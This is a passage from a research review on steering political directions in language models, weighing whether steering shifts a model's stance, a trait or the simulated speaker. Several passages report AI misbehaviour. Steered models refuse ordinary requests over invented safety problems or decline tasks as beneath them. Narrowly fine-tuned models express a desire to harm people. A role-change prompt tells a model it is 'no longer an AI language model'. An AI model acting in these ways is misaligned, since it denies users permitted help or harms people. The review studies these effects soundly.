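The model can also invent a source without a partisan push. It wrote the Turley byline, with a date and time of publication, after Tam had removed the partisan direction. Perhaps the direction influences which name the model chooses, while something in the prompt makes it write the kind of text that contains names and bylines.

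### Who was speaking?

A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the Assistant's reply begins. The template makes the Assistant the speaker. Tam used unfinished sentences and bare questions as prompts and does not mention a template.

The completions read like continuations of published text rather than answers to a user. After the question "What's the biggest challenge facing young people today?", the model pushed left wrote "5 experts weigh in", as if the question were a headline. Asked what the American Dream means today, it wrote a blurb for a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, who writes about race in America. Pushed right, it wrote a description of an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour*, a conservative podcast, in which "we talk to" the historian Wilfred McClay, where "we" refers to the podcast's makers.

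If there was no template, the model had to infer from a few words what sort of document it was continuing and who had written it, and steering could affect that inference. The podcast is therefore good evidence that steering in a partisan direction can influence which speaker the model chooses when the prompt doesn't specify one, but poor evidence about what the same steering does to the Assistant's answer.

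An invented quotation also doesn't necessarily mean that the speaker has changed. In the Medicare example, the speaker is whoever is reporting Brooks's words, probably a journalist. A conservative Assistant might quote Brooks too, just as it might prefer the Cato Institute's figures. The Barone byline is stronger evidence that steering selects a different persona, because it presents the columnist as the author.

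### Changes that a control would have to match

Tam also reports no comparison with a random direction, which matters because almost any disturbance can change what a model writes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction linked to a particular behaviour from all 80 layers of a model, then repeated the experiment with a random direction, testing both on two separate halves of the data. Removing the random direction changed 42 of 50 completions in one half and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour remained. Removing the direction linked to the behaviour left only 9 cases of it in one half and 5 in the other.

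Changes in what a steered model writes, such as a different city or a different expert, show that a direction is political only if they go toward the predicted side more often than they would after a random push of the same size.

Tam also tested five questions without explicit political content. At a strength of 0.15, the model steered left recommended moving to Austin, Portland, Denver or Seattle and praised music, food trucks and technology jobs. Steered right, it recommended Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa because they were affordable. These lists fit common ideas of where American liberals and conservatives want to live. They also fit Tam's view that the model adapts its answers to an inferred user, since good advice about moving depends on who is asking.

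The answers about young people did not differ in the predicted direction. When steered left, the model mentioned social media, mental health, climate change and economic uncertainty. When steered right, it said that young people lacked affordable housing, education and jobs that pay a living wage, which sounds more like a Democrat than a Republican. Tam includes this prompt among those with markedly different answers.

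Tam says steering did not affect the answers about cars and home energy, and concludes that the direction acts selectively on culturally loaded subjects. The energy answers are almost identical, but the car answers differ. The model recommended a Honda CR-V when steered left, and listed a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Prius when steered right. This doesn't look like a conservative shift, and it may be chance. But if chance can change the car, it can also change some of the cities, and we can't tell how many from one printed answer per setting.

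Comparing a partisan direction with a random one may be too easy a test. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that directions for positive emotions moved a Mistral model's answers to a German voter questionnaire to the left, and those for negative emotions moved them to the right. The party rankings stayed the same across all 84 steered conditions. So a mood direction can change policy answers even though its labels have nothing to do with politics. To show that a partisan direction does something more specific, researchers would need to compare it with directions for anger, cheerfulness and bluntness.

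### Removing the direction

Removal should be simpler to interpret than a push, because it doesn't add anything partisan. Tam subtracts from the activation whatever part of it lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v has length one. The partisan score at layer 18 is then exactly zero. The result was a neutral biography of Sanders and a balanced sentence about the minimum wage, but a conservative criticism of Medicare for All and a liberal warning about Obamacare repeal. Tam also describes the Supreme Court completion as left-leaning. Yet it called adding seats "a disaster for American democracy", which in recent debates has been mainly a conservative complaint.

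Tam suggests three reasons for these leftover leanings. The model may have a general leftward lean spread throughout its weights, partisanship may occupy other dimensions that the probe missed, or later layers may restore the signal. A general leftward lean cannot explain the Medicare completion. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed its direction at every layer instead of one because later layers might restore the signal.

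A score of zero may also not be neutral. A logistic regression predicts party from v · h + b, where b is a constant, so it favors neither party when the score, v · h, equals −b. If b isn't zero, setting the score to zero pushes the model slightly toward one party. But that would produce much the same lean on every topic, whereas the completions lean in different directions. Further dimensions or restored signals are better explanations.

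To see what the direction contains, Tam used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few "features" in a large dictionary. A feature often responds to one recognisable theme. Tam's SAE had 32,768 features, with at most 64 active at once. Five of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party responded almost exclusively to one party's tweets. One covered Republican attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration, censorship and energy, and another covered Democratic messages about voting rights. A less specific feature responded to angry exchanges from both sides, and the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly split 16 to 14 between the parties. Tam attributes its high rank to its large variance rather than to a consistent party signal.

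So most of the recognisable features are a party's favourite subjects, not positions on an issue. This may be why steering changed the sources and framing in the Obamacare example but not the conclusion.

### One model shifts and another refuses

Questions with two answer choices keep a model from writing free-form text, such as a podcast description. Kabir (2025) used such questions in *When Models Refuse* to compare Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google. The paper, which Kabir revised in June 2026, continues Kabir and colleagues' study of ideological depth.

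The 1,000 questions were designed to detect liberal views, and each had two answers, A and B. Kabir used 874 to build the steering directions and 126 to test the models. One steering method added the difference between average activations, and another used selected SAE features. Kabir also tried versions of each test question that included an argument for or against the statement.

In an initial sweep across layers, with steering strengths of −1 and 1, Gemma's probability of a liberal answer ranged from 45% to nearly 100%, while Llama's stayed between 80% and 96%. In the main experiment, Gemma gave steadily more conservative answers as the steering became stronger and rarely refused. For Llama, both methods mainly increased refusals, whether or not the prompt included arguments.

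A persona prompt had a similar effect. Kabir told each model that it was "no longer an AI language model" but a person with strong conservative values, and listed those values. Gemma usually complied, but Llama often refused, especially on socially contentious subjects.

When Kabir steered both models to the right and added arguments to the questions, Gemma shifted further than Llama but answered less consistently. On some topics, Llama was more consistent because it kept giving liberal answers or refusing. Still, a stance should hold when a question is reworded or includes a weak counter-argument. Gemma's answers often changed in these cases, so they did not amount to a stable conservative position.

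### A missing ability or a resisting Assistant

Kabir argues that Llama refuses because it lacks the internal features needed to reason as a conservative. On average, a political statement activated 7.3 times as many SAE features in Gemma as in Llama. Over all 126 statements, Gemma activated 18,458 different features and Llama 4,412, out of about 131,000 in each dictionary.

This count includes every feature that responded to a political statement, except those active only on the marker that begins the text. Kabir calls these political features, but some may respond to grammar or general vocabulary. Counting only features that were stronger on average for one side's answers than for the other's gives 334 for Gemma and 167 for Llama. Counting those that were active more often for one side gives 368 and 157. Gemma still has more on both counts, but only about twice as many.

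The two dictionaries also come from different projects, and Llama's was trained on the base version of the model. Kabir points out that they are the same size and their training texts are comparable. But the number of features active at once depends partly on how each SAE limits it, so the ratio reflects the SAEs as well as the models.

Kabir's removal experiment shows more directly that damaging a model's internal features can produce refusals. When Kabir set 71 political features in Gemma to zero, the model's refusals on most topics rose sharply from a negligible level. It often gave generic, cautious replies and sometimes failed to follow the instructions at all. Kabir does not report what happens after removing 71 other, equally active features, so the effect may not be specific to political features. The experiment also does not establish that Llama refuses for the same reason.

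Llama can write conservative text. Tam's version called Sanders a representative of "the radical left" and cited the Cato Institute against a higher minimum wage, and the base model readily continued a sentence as the Heritage Foundation. This is hard to reconcile with a general lack of conservative features. A narrower version of Kabir's explanation could still be right, because continuing a familiar slogan takes less understanding than applying conservative principles to 126 different questions.

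Alternatively, the model may be able to take the conservative side, but its Assistant has learned not to. Post-training teaches chat models to avoid certain requests, and Llama refused the conservative persona most often on subjects where developers are likely to encourage caution. Zhang also found that steering affected liberal and conservative outputs differently, and suggested post-training as a possible cause. Refusing is also typical of the Assistant, whereas a conservative columnist would have little reason to decline a question about abortion.

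Kabir counts both polite refusals and failures to give any answer as refusals, which makes it hard to choose between these explanations. If Llama mostly wrote that it could not take political positions, resistance would be the better explanation. If it mostly produced confused text, the steering may have been too strong for it to write coherently.

### The Political Compass in five languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. The model had to choose one of four responses to each, from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". The test's economic and social scores both run from −10 to 10.

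They built their directions from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English. Like Kim and colleagues, they trained a probe on each attention head and steered the heads with the best probes, in this case 256 of 1,024. The best probe classified 90% of the texts correctly. To steer the heads, they added the difference between the average conservative and liberal activations, rather than the probe's weights, at a strength of 20, 25 or 30.

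In English, the answers moved toward the intended side under all 11 wordings of the instruction. Gurgurov and colleagues plot these shifts on the compass but don't give the coordinates, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with Kabir's results. The wordings changed only the request for an opinion ("What is your view", "Give your verdict"), while the propositions stayed the same. A model that had become more inclined to agree or disagree in general could therefore show the same consistency, if the test's scoring turned that habit into a shift on the compass.

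The directions also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, although every text used to build them was in English. This suggests they encode something more general than the phrases of American partisans.

The side effects are easier to quantify. Gurgurov and colleagues counted how many answers were useless, meaning refusals, errors or replies in which the model referred to itself as a language model. At a strength of 25, the averages were:

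| Language | Unsteered | Pushed right | Pushed left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.09 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

The zero for English steered right matters most, because Kabir describes this model as lacking the features for conservative answers. The model could give them when steering was applied to many heads across many layers. The questions also differed, and the model may treat agreeing with a proposition about globalisation as less partisan than answering as a conservative on abortion.

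Results in the other languages also count against the idea that the Assistant simply resists conservative views. In Turkish, the leftward push made more than half of the 62 answers useless and the rightward push almost none, while in Romanian the pattern was reversed. Gurgurov and colleagues think differences in training data between languages may be responsible. Some of what looks like political resistance may therefore be ordinary damage from pushing the activations too far in a language the model handles less well.

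### Where each reading fits

The stance reading fits the Political Compass results most easily, because the answers changed under 11 wordings and in several languages, as they should if the model's position had changed. It also fits the Medicare example and Gemma's move toward conservative answers. It fits poorly with the Obamacare example, where the supposedly conservative speaker opposes repeal, and the Supreme Court example, where the two sides' arguments are nearly swapped. Gemma's inconsistency under counter-arguments suggests at most a weak stance. The reading also gives no particular reason to expect a podcast description or a columnist's byline.

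Those are the observations the speaker reading explains best. It can also explain the lists of cities, since they resemble what different magazines might recommend to their readers. It can even explain the Obamacare example if the push selected a news report instead of an opinion column. That flexibility is a weakness, because almost any text has some possible author. Offit is still an odd choice for a conservative speaker, and the Turley byline appeared without any partisan push. A single letter or a ticked questionnaire box is too little text to show whether the speaker changed.

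The trait interpretation explains the loss of caution in phrases like "the radical left", and the emotion experiment makes it plausible that a shift in mood could change policy answers. But the trait would also need political associations, because a loss of caution alone would not explain why one completion refers to the Economic Policy Institute and the other to the Cato Institute.

Refusals complicate the version of the trait reading that involves the Assistant. If steering Llama to the right moved it away from its usual Assistant character, as Tam's completions might suggest, it should have refused Kabir's questions less often, but it refused more often. The stance and speaker readings can explain this only by adding that post-training makes the Assistant resist the new position or character. Another explanation, which doesn't require such resistance, is that Tam's prompts didn't specify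 who was speaking, while Kabir's asked a chat model for its own answer.

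## The case that the model's stance has moved

A steered model has changed its stance if the same persona held one position before steering and holds another after it. The original position must be stable, and the new one must persist when questions are reworded and extend to related issues.

Researchers can check whether a model has a stable stance before any steering. The results depend heavily on the model, the issue and how they ask the questions.

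### How stable the starting position is

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them international disputes such as who owns Crimea. They worded each question three ways and took the majority answer as the model's position. They then tried to change that position by adding an opposing argument, giving arguments for both sides, reversing the question or translating it. Of the 216 resulting positions, 118 stayed the same under every method. Grok-3-mini changed its position on five issues and Mistral 7B on 19. No method changed any model's position on whether Palestinians are oppressed.

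Some of these tests are strict. A person who changes their mind after hearing a counter-argument still had an opinion beforehand, so the paraphrases alone are a better guide to whether a position exists. For 174 of the 216 positions, no paraphrase produced the opposite answer. Most of the other 42 came from a few issues. Eight of the nine models were inconsistent about Kashmir, while none was inconsistent about equal rights for women.

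Questionnaire results are similar. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to the official Political Compass statements with answers to paraphrased versions. Across the 62 statements, the correlation was 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French, yet individual models' scores could still change substantially. One reason this can happen is that a correlation is unaffected by any shift that applies equally to all statements, such as a model agreeing slightly more with every paraphrase.

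*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* uses Cohen's κ to measure how closely a model's answers to American survey questions agree when the instruction changes. A κ of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The original instruction told models to pretend to be an American voter. Across 33 models, the average κ was about 0.7 both when the instruction was reworded and when the pretence was dropped. Several models refused when asked to answer "as an LLM", but those that still answered most questions kept an average κ above 0.6. This is encouraging for the stance reading, which is about the Assistant rather than a voter it is playing.

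The same study suggests that post-training makes positions more coherent. In three model families, the base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative survey answers, whereas the post-trained versions were about as consistent as strongly partisan voters. This consistency disappeared when the models voted on congressional bills and Supreme Court cases, whose text rarely makes clear which side is conservative. Some of the coherence in the surveys may therefore come from recognising the liberal answer rather than from a view about the policy that would also guide a vote on a bill.

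A model's stance is less consistent across question formats than across rewordings of the same question. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice questions about whether it supported the post's position, wrote a reply to the politician, and wrote a comment to go with a quotation of the post. In 1,460 of the 2,000 cases they examined in detail from Google's Gemma 3 12B, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. All three formats gave the same stance in only 714 of those (48.9%), or a little over a third of the 2,000 cases.

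Neither larger models nor post-trained ones were reliably more consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Tam, Kabir and Gurgurov's group all steered, agreement across the multiple-choice questions was about 62%, or 74% when Osman and colleagues excluded "neutral" and "not sure" answers.

They caution that disagreement between formats need not mean that the underlying stance is unstable. Two annotators reviewed 90 responses from 30 inconsistent cases. They found only three errors by the model that had classified the stances, but 22 responses expressed weak or qualified agreement or disagreement, and ten addressed something other than the post's main claim. A polite reservation in a reply and a "neutral" on a form could come from the same view.

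Reversals caused by loaded language are harder to explain away. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on matched pairs of questions that differed only in politically contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for the three closed models. Nearly all the closed models' reversals came from the multiple-choice answers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of pairs. The other two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5, never did so in more than 0.9%. Some current models therefore hold stable positions on many issues, while others do not.

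In the seven open models, contested terms moved answers by an average of 0.88 points on a five-point scale. Telling a model that the user was conservative rather than liberal moved them by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. A steering effect smaller than that of changing "undocumented" to "illegal" is weak evidence of a new position. The results of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also suggest that Gurgurov's group would have run a tougher test if it had reworded the Political Compass propositions as well as the request for an opinion.

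### Political neurons

A change of stance should spread to related issues, so a model may have an internal mechanism that these issues share. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on one political topic also shifts its answers on others. For example, a model trained on right-leaning answers about race moves to the right on the economy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) then looked for a shared mechanism in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*.

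They searched among neurons, the individual units in each layer's MLP, in two Llama and two Qwen models of between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their data contained about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For every topic they fine-tuned one copy of the model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They then ran the same text through both copies and scored each neuron i by how much its activation differed:

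S_i = √( Σ (a_i,right − a_i,left)² / T )

Here a_i,right and a_i,left are the neuron's activations in the two copies at the same token, the sum covers every token in the responses, and T is the number of those tokens. Zhang and colleagues kept roughly the top 5% of neurons for each topic. They called a neuron "general" if they kept it for all six topics, and "topic-specific" if they kept it for a given topic but not for all six. About 4.35% of all neurons were general and about 0.65% were topic-specific.

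About 87% of the neurons selected for a typical topic were the same ones every time. Chance cannot explain this much overlap, but a shared political code is only one possible explanation. The score uses raw differences and doesn't adjust for how much a neuron's activation normally varies, so a neuron whose activation varies widely could be selected whatever the training data were about. Most of the selected neurons were in the topmost layers. A useful comparison would be to fine-tune one copy of the model on formal answers about cooking and another on informal ones, then count how many of the same neurons are selected.

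To find out what the neurons do, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while the second model runs. They gave the right-leaning copy a question, recorded the activations of the chosen neurons, and inserted them into the original model as it wrote its answer. All its other neurons worked as usual. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each answer left- or right-leaning, and the researchers averaged the labels into a score from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right).

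The original Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.78 on the economy, meaning about 89% of its answers leaned left, and −0.23 on crime. Patching the general neurons moved its answers to the right on every topic. Patching the neurons specific to one topic moved its answers on that topic and had little effect on the others. The same pattern appeared in the other three models, though Zhang and colleagues show the sizes of these shifts only in charts.

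They also froze the general neurons during fine-tuning, which reduced the spill-over onto other topics by about 20% on average. They measured spill-over as the root-mean-square change in the scores of the five topics that were not in the training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, spill-over fell by a third, from an average of 0.63 to 0.42. Freezing randomly chosen neurons instead left it at 0.69, so the choice of neurons matters. The benefit varied widely with the training topic. Spill-over fell from 0.85 to 0.43 when the topic was crime, but only from 0.55 to 0.51 when it was science.

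Zhang and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode the model's political stance, but their prompt makes this hard to accept. The prompt names no side, but it requires the model to write a response "reflecting a leaning perspective" and to make sure that an evaluator can infer the leaning. The model has to write something partisan even if it would otherwise take no position, and the evaluator cannot rate an answer as neutral or mixed. The score therefore measures which side the model presents when it has to present one. A neuron that helped the model choose between two partisan characters would also pass all of these tests.

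The left-leaning and right-leaning answers in the training data may also differ in how direct they are. In the one printed pair, the question is whether the American criminal justice system treats black people less fairly than white people. The left-leaning answer says it does and lists the disparities. The right-leaning answer warns against generalising and says each case should be judged on its evidence, without choosing any of the options offered. If many pairs are like this, some of the "political" neurons may respond to bluntness and hedging.

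The topic-specific neurons are still hard to explain if steering selects a different persona. If patching had made the model write as a typical conservative, its answers should have shifted on immigration and gender as well as on crime. A shift that stays mostly within one topic looks more like a changed opinion. This evidence would be stronger if Zhang and colleagues had also patched in an equal number of random neurons, because patching in any sizeable set of neurons from a model trained on right-leaning answers about crime might carry over some of those answers.

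### Changing what a fixed character chooses

Better evidence that steering can change a decision and leave the character alone comes from outside politics. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied which tasks a model chooses to do. They showed Gemma 3 27B two tasks at a time, drawn from a pool of 6,000 that included everyday chat requests and competition mathematics, and had it choose one to complete. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. The model they fitted treats the appeal of a task as slightly random from one occasion to the next, which gives

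P(i chosen over j) = Φ( (μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²) )

where μ is a task's utility, σ is the spread of its appeal, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Two tasks with equal utilities are each chosen half the time. If the gap between them equals the combined spread in the denominator, the model chooses the better one about 84% of the time.

Gilg and colleagues then trained a ridge regression to predict these utilities from the residual stream at the end of the user's message. They used no persona prompt at this stage, so the utilities and the direction came from the default Assistant. The predictions had a correlation with the measured utilities of 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics left out of the training data. A similar probe trained on a separate model's summary of each task's text did worse on both, which suggests that the direction encodes more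 than a description of the task.

The researchers added the direction to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other to steer the choice between them. The largest steering vector was 6% as long as the average activation. Steering moved the Assistant's rate of choosing a given task from about 1% at one extreme to about 99% at the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

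They repeated this with the same direction under six persona prompts: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and a cruel man named Damien Kross. On average, steering raised the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%. The increase ranged from 81 to 96 percentage points across the characters.

The model even made choices that its persona prompt opposed. Kross's prompt says that constructive tasks disgust him, yet when Gilg and colleagues applied the push to a constructive task, the model chose it over a destructive one. Following the persona prompt more closely can't alone explain this, because that would have favoured the destructive task. Nor can a switch to a kinder persona alone, because the model would then have favoured the constructive task wherever the push went, whereas its choice followed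 the push. Steering still moved the choice probability from about 10% to 90% when the persona prompt was in an earlier message.

This shows that one direction can change what a fixed character chooses, which is the kind of effect the stance reading depends on. A direction might make the same Assistant favour a policy it previously opposed, much as this one made Kross favour a task he was supposed to hate.

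Some evidence also suggests that the characters represent preferences in a shared way, even when they prefer different things. Kross's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the direction trained on the Assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. That prediction is weak, but the correlation would have been negative if the direction encoded only the Assistant's tastes. For every pair of the seven characters, including the default Assistant, a probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the similarity of their tastes could explain.

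The main measure was which of two tasks the model chose, and this is a narrow test of whether the character stayed the same. It gives little evidence of whether the model would still have sounded like a mathematician or a slacker in conversation. Gilg and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks do not exclude every explanation based on how prominent a task is in the prompt. Steering may have made one task stand out without making it more attractive.

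Gilg and colleagues steered only the words that described the two options, adding the direction to one and subtracting it from the other. Kim and colleagues added their ideology direction at every token, including those of the model's own essay, so their steering could more easily have changed the writer. Applying an ideology direction only to the words of competing policies would match Gilg and colleagues' experiment more closely.

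### From tasks to politics

Gilg and colleagues tested how their direction responds to political statements, though they did not steer political opinions. They turned survey questions into first-person liberal and conservative statements and placed them in the model's reply, as if the model had written them. They then read the preference score at the end of the reply under two persona prompts, one a progressive Democrat and the other a conservative Republican.

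In Qwen 3.5 122B, a much larger model, switching between the prompts reversed which side's statements scored higher. In Gemma, the score gap between liberal and conservative statements was large under the Democrat prompt and nearly vanished under the Republican one, but it did not reverse. One possible reason is that Gemma's default lean persists under the Republican prompt and partly cancels its effect.

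The reversal in Qwen suggests that political approval uses some of the same representation as a preference between tasks. But the reversal came from changing the speaker, so it fits both the stance reading and the speaker reading, and does not show that a fixed speaker's stance changed. Without a persona prompt, the probe trained on a separate model's text summaries was about as good at telling liberal statements from conservative ones, so part of the political score may come from the content of the statements.

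Preference directions and ideology directions also change different things. Pushing the words "Medicare for All" along a preference direction should make the proposal more appealing to a socialist and a libertarian alike. An ideology direction should make that proposal less appealing and a tax cut more appealing, without anyone marking which words to push. The task experiments show that a model can have a preference direction. They don't settle whether directions built from congressional tweets or politicians' names work in a similar way, since those directions also carry information about who is speaking.

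The steering result also does not extend to every model. Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted task utilities even better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering barely worked in Qwen. In a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing at any of six layers was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Pushes up to 40 times stronger did not restore the effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering at a single layer may suit Qwen poorly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They also suggest that larger models may keep the preferences of different characters more separate. When they fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, instead of using a prompt, the Assistant's direction barely predicted the new character's preferences (a correlation of −0.10).

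Even in Gemma, ordinary choices do not depend on the direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it, the model made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with agreement as low as 75% at some layers. The researchers suggest that the model spreads the computation of a choice over many other directions. Steering with a vector can thus override a decision even if the model does not normally rely on that vector to make it. The same could be true of an ideology direction that reliably moves answers to the right, so successful steering would not establish that the vector contains the Assistant's original stance.

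Gilg and colleagues got a different kind of result when they steered open-ended replies instead of choices. They asked the model, under the Kross prompt, what makes a meaningful life. Without steering, it declined to play the part and answered as an AI assistant, recommending empathy, growth and helping others. With positive steering, it answered as Kross, who found meaning in betrayal and other people's misfortune. The two opinions came from different personas, the Assistant and Kross, so the contrast between them doesn't show that the model's view of life reversed.

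The contrarian persona became more contrarian under the same steering. With no persona prompt, the model's manner changed, but it did not become cruel. Steering in one direction made it assert its own preferences and turn down tasks as beneath it, while steering in the other made it refuse ordinary requests because of safety problems it had made up. Political steering studies mostly collect essays and completed sentences, which are closer to these open-ended replies than to a choice between two tasks.

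## The case that the model is simulating another speaker

When Gilg and colleagues steered open-ended replies under the Kross prompt, the answer changed because a different character gave it. On the speaker reading, political steering works the same way. The model can already write as a conservative, and steering makes that character more likely to speak.

### Where the idea comes from

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a very simple version of this case, using an imagined encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, and nothing in it states the author's type.

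Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small language model on them. The articles the model wrote contradicted each other, but most were coherent individually, with 31% fitting an A-type author and 33% a B-type author. The other 36% fitted only an O-type author. A linear probe on the model's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting activations to the average for A-type articles, which is close to what steering does, the model wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time.

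This example can't distinguish a change of speaker from a change of opinion, because an A-type author is just a set of opinions. But it does show why it is natural to interpret steering a base model as changing the speaker. Andreas argues that we shouldn't expect a base model as a whole to hold any belief about a proposition, since only the authors it models have beliefs. If the model has no default author, there is no one whose opinion steering could change, whereas a chat model has the Assistant as its default.

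The pseudonymous writer janus developed a similar view in the essay "Simulators" (2022), which distinguishes the model from the characters it simulates. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to someone playing 20 questions who never settles on an object and only gives answers that fit the earlier ones. Each answer narrows the set of possible objects, just as each sentence a chatbot writes narrows the set of characters who could be speaking. Almost anyone could say "Medicare for All would", but continuing with "be a nightmare for taxpayers" rules out most liberals. The comparison describes the chatbot's behaviour and doesn't imply that the model explicitly represents each character.

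### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues credit all three works and apply the idea to chat models. They claim that a post-trained model still simulates characters, and that post-training mainly refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the response in that example.

Their most striking evidence comes from the side effects of training. When researchers train a model to put security flaws in code, it also starts to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. The two behaviours have little in common except that the same kind of person might do both. The wider change does not occur if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it on request is not evidence of malice. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, also said that the United States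 has 38 states, as a 19th-century author might. Similarly, if political steering selects a speaker, pushing the model toward one opinion should also bring out that speaker's other habits.

Studies of activations fit this account. In versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, one sparse autoencoder feature controlled the harmful behaviour more strongly than any other. That feature also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. The harmful Assistant therefore seems to draw on what the model had already learned about such characters.

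Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat template. The model continued the text as part of a computer file that included software settings. If Tam's prompts also lacked a chat template, this result makes the podcast description and newspaper bylines in Tam's experiments less surprising.

Other observations fit the speaker reading less easily, and Marks and colleagues call them "complicating evidence". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a character with incompatible traits. This could also explain the steered Llama-2 essay that both supported and opposed same-sex marriage. But if coherent and incoherent essays both fit the speaker reading,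 neither is strong evidence for it.

A coin-flip experiment raises a different problem. The user's message tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user will ask a harmless probability question if a coin lands heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to finish the user's sentence. Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

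The Assistant's preferences affected words that were supposed to be the user's. One possible explanation, which Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage", is that the Assistant's traits spread to other characters. If political leanings spread too, a simulated conservative may keep some of the Assistant's liberalism. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour their account explains.

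### Steering as a change in the odds

To apply this to steering, we need an account of how adding a vector could change the speaker. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the probability that a person produces the words u after the context c as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here z is the speaker's state, including beliefs, emotions and goals. The first factor is the probability that a speaker in state z would write u, and the second is the probability of that kind of speaker given the context. Kang and colleagues argue that a base model learns to approximate this mixture. Generating text then amounts to picking a speaker at random and writing what that speaker would write.

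Suppose there are only two possible speakers, the Assistant and a conservative columnist, and let π be the probability of the columnist. The formula becomes

p(u) = π p(u | columnist) + (1 − π) p(u | Assistant)

Suppose also that the later layers work out π from the activation h as a logistic regression would:

log(π / (1 − π)) = w · h + b

The left side is the log-odds that the speaker is the columnist. Steering replaces h with h + αv, which adds α(w · v) to the log-odds. This amount depends on the direction and the steering strength but not on the prompt. Steering changes which speaker is likely without changing either speaker's opinions.

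A shift of 3 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. A 5% chance of the columnist means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. After the shift, the odds are 1.06 and the chance is 51%. The same push has much less effect if a persona prompt has already made the columnist very unlikely:

| Chance of the columnist before steering | After a shift of 3 | After a second shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|
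| 5% | 51% | 95.5% |
| 0.1%, because of a persona prompt | 2% | 29% |

Post-training could have a similar effect to the persona prompt in the second row. In *The Neutral Mask*, the same push raised the partisan score equally in the base and post-trained versions of Llama, but only the base model then mocked diversity programmes. We would expect this if partisan speakers were already much less likely in the post-trained model before the push.

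However, the formula describes chat models less well than base models. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions by having them continue the human side of conversations. The base models assigned roughly the same probability to real human replies as to their own, while the post-trained models assigned much higher probability to their own. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training gives the model one consistent voice, so the speaker's personality no longer depends much on the context. Most political steering studies use chat models, where steering may have to overcome this fixed voice before it can select a different persona.

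### Why slant alone cannot reveal a change of speaker

Suppose the Assistant's essays have an average slant of −0.4, where positive numbers are conservative, and the columnist's average 0.8. If the columnist's share of the essays rises from 5% to 51% to 95.5%, the overall average rises from −0.34 to 0.21 to 0.75. A single speaker who gradually became more conservative could produce the same averages, so the correlation Kim and colleagues found between steering strength and slant fits both the stance reading and the speaker reading.

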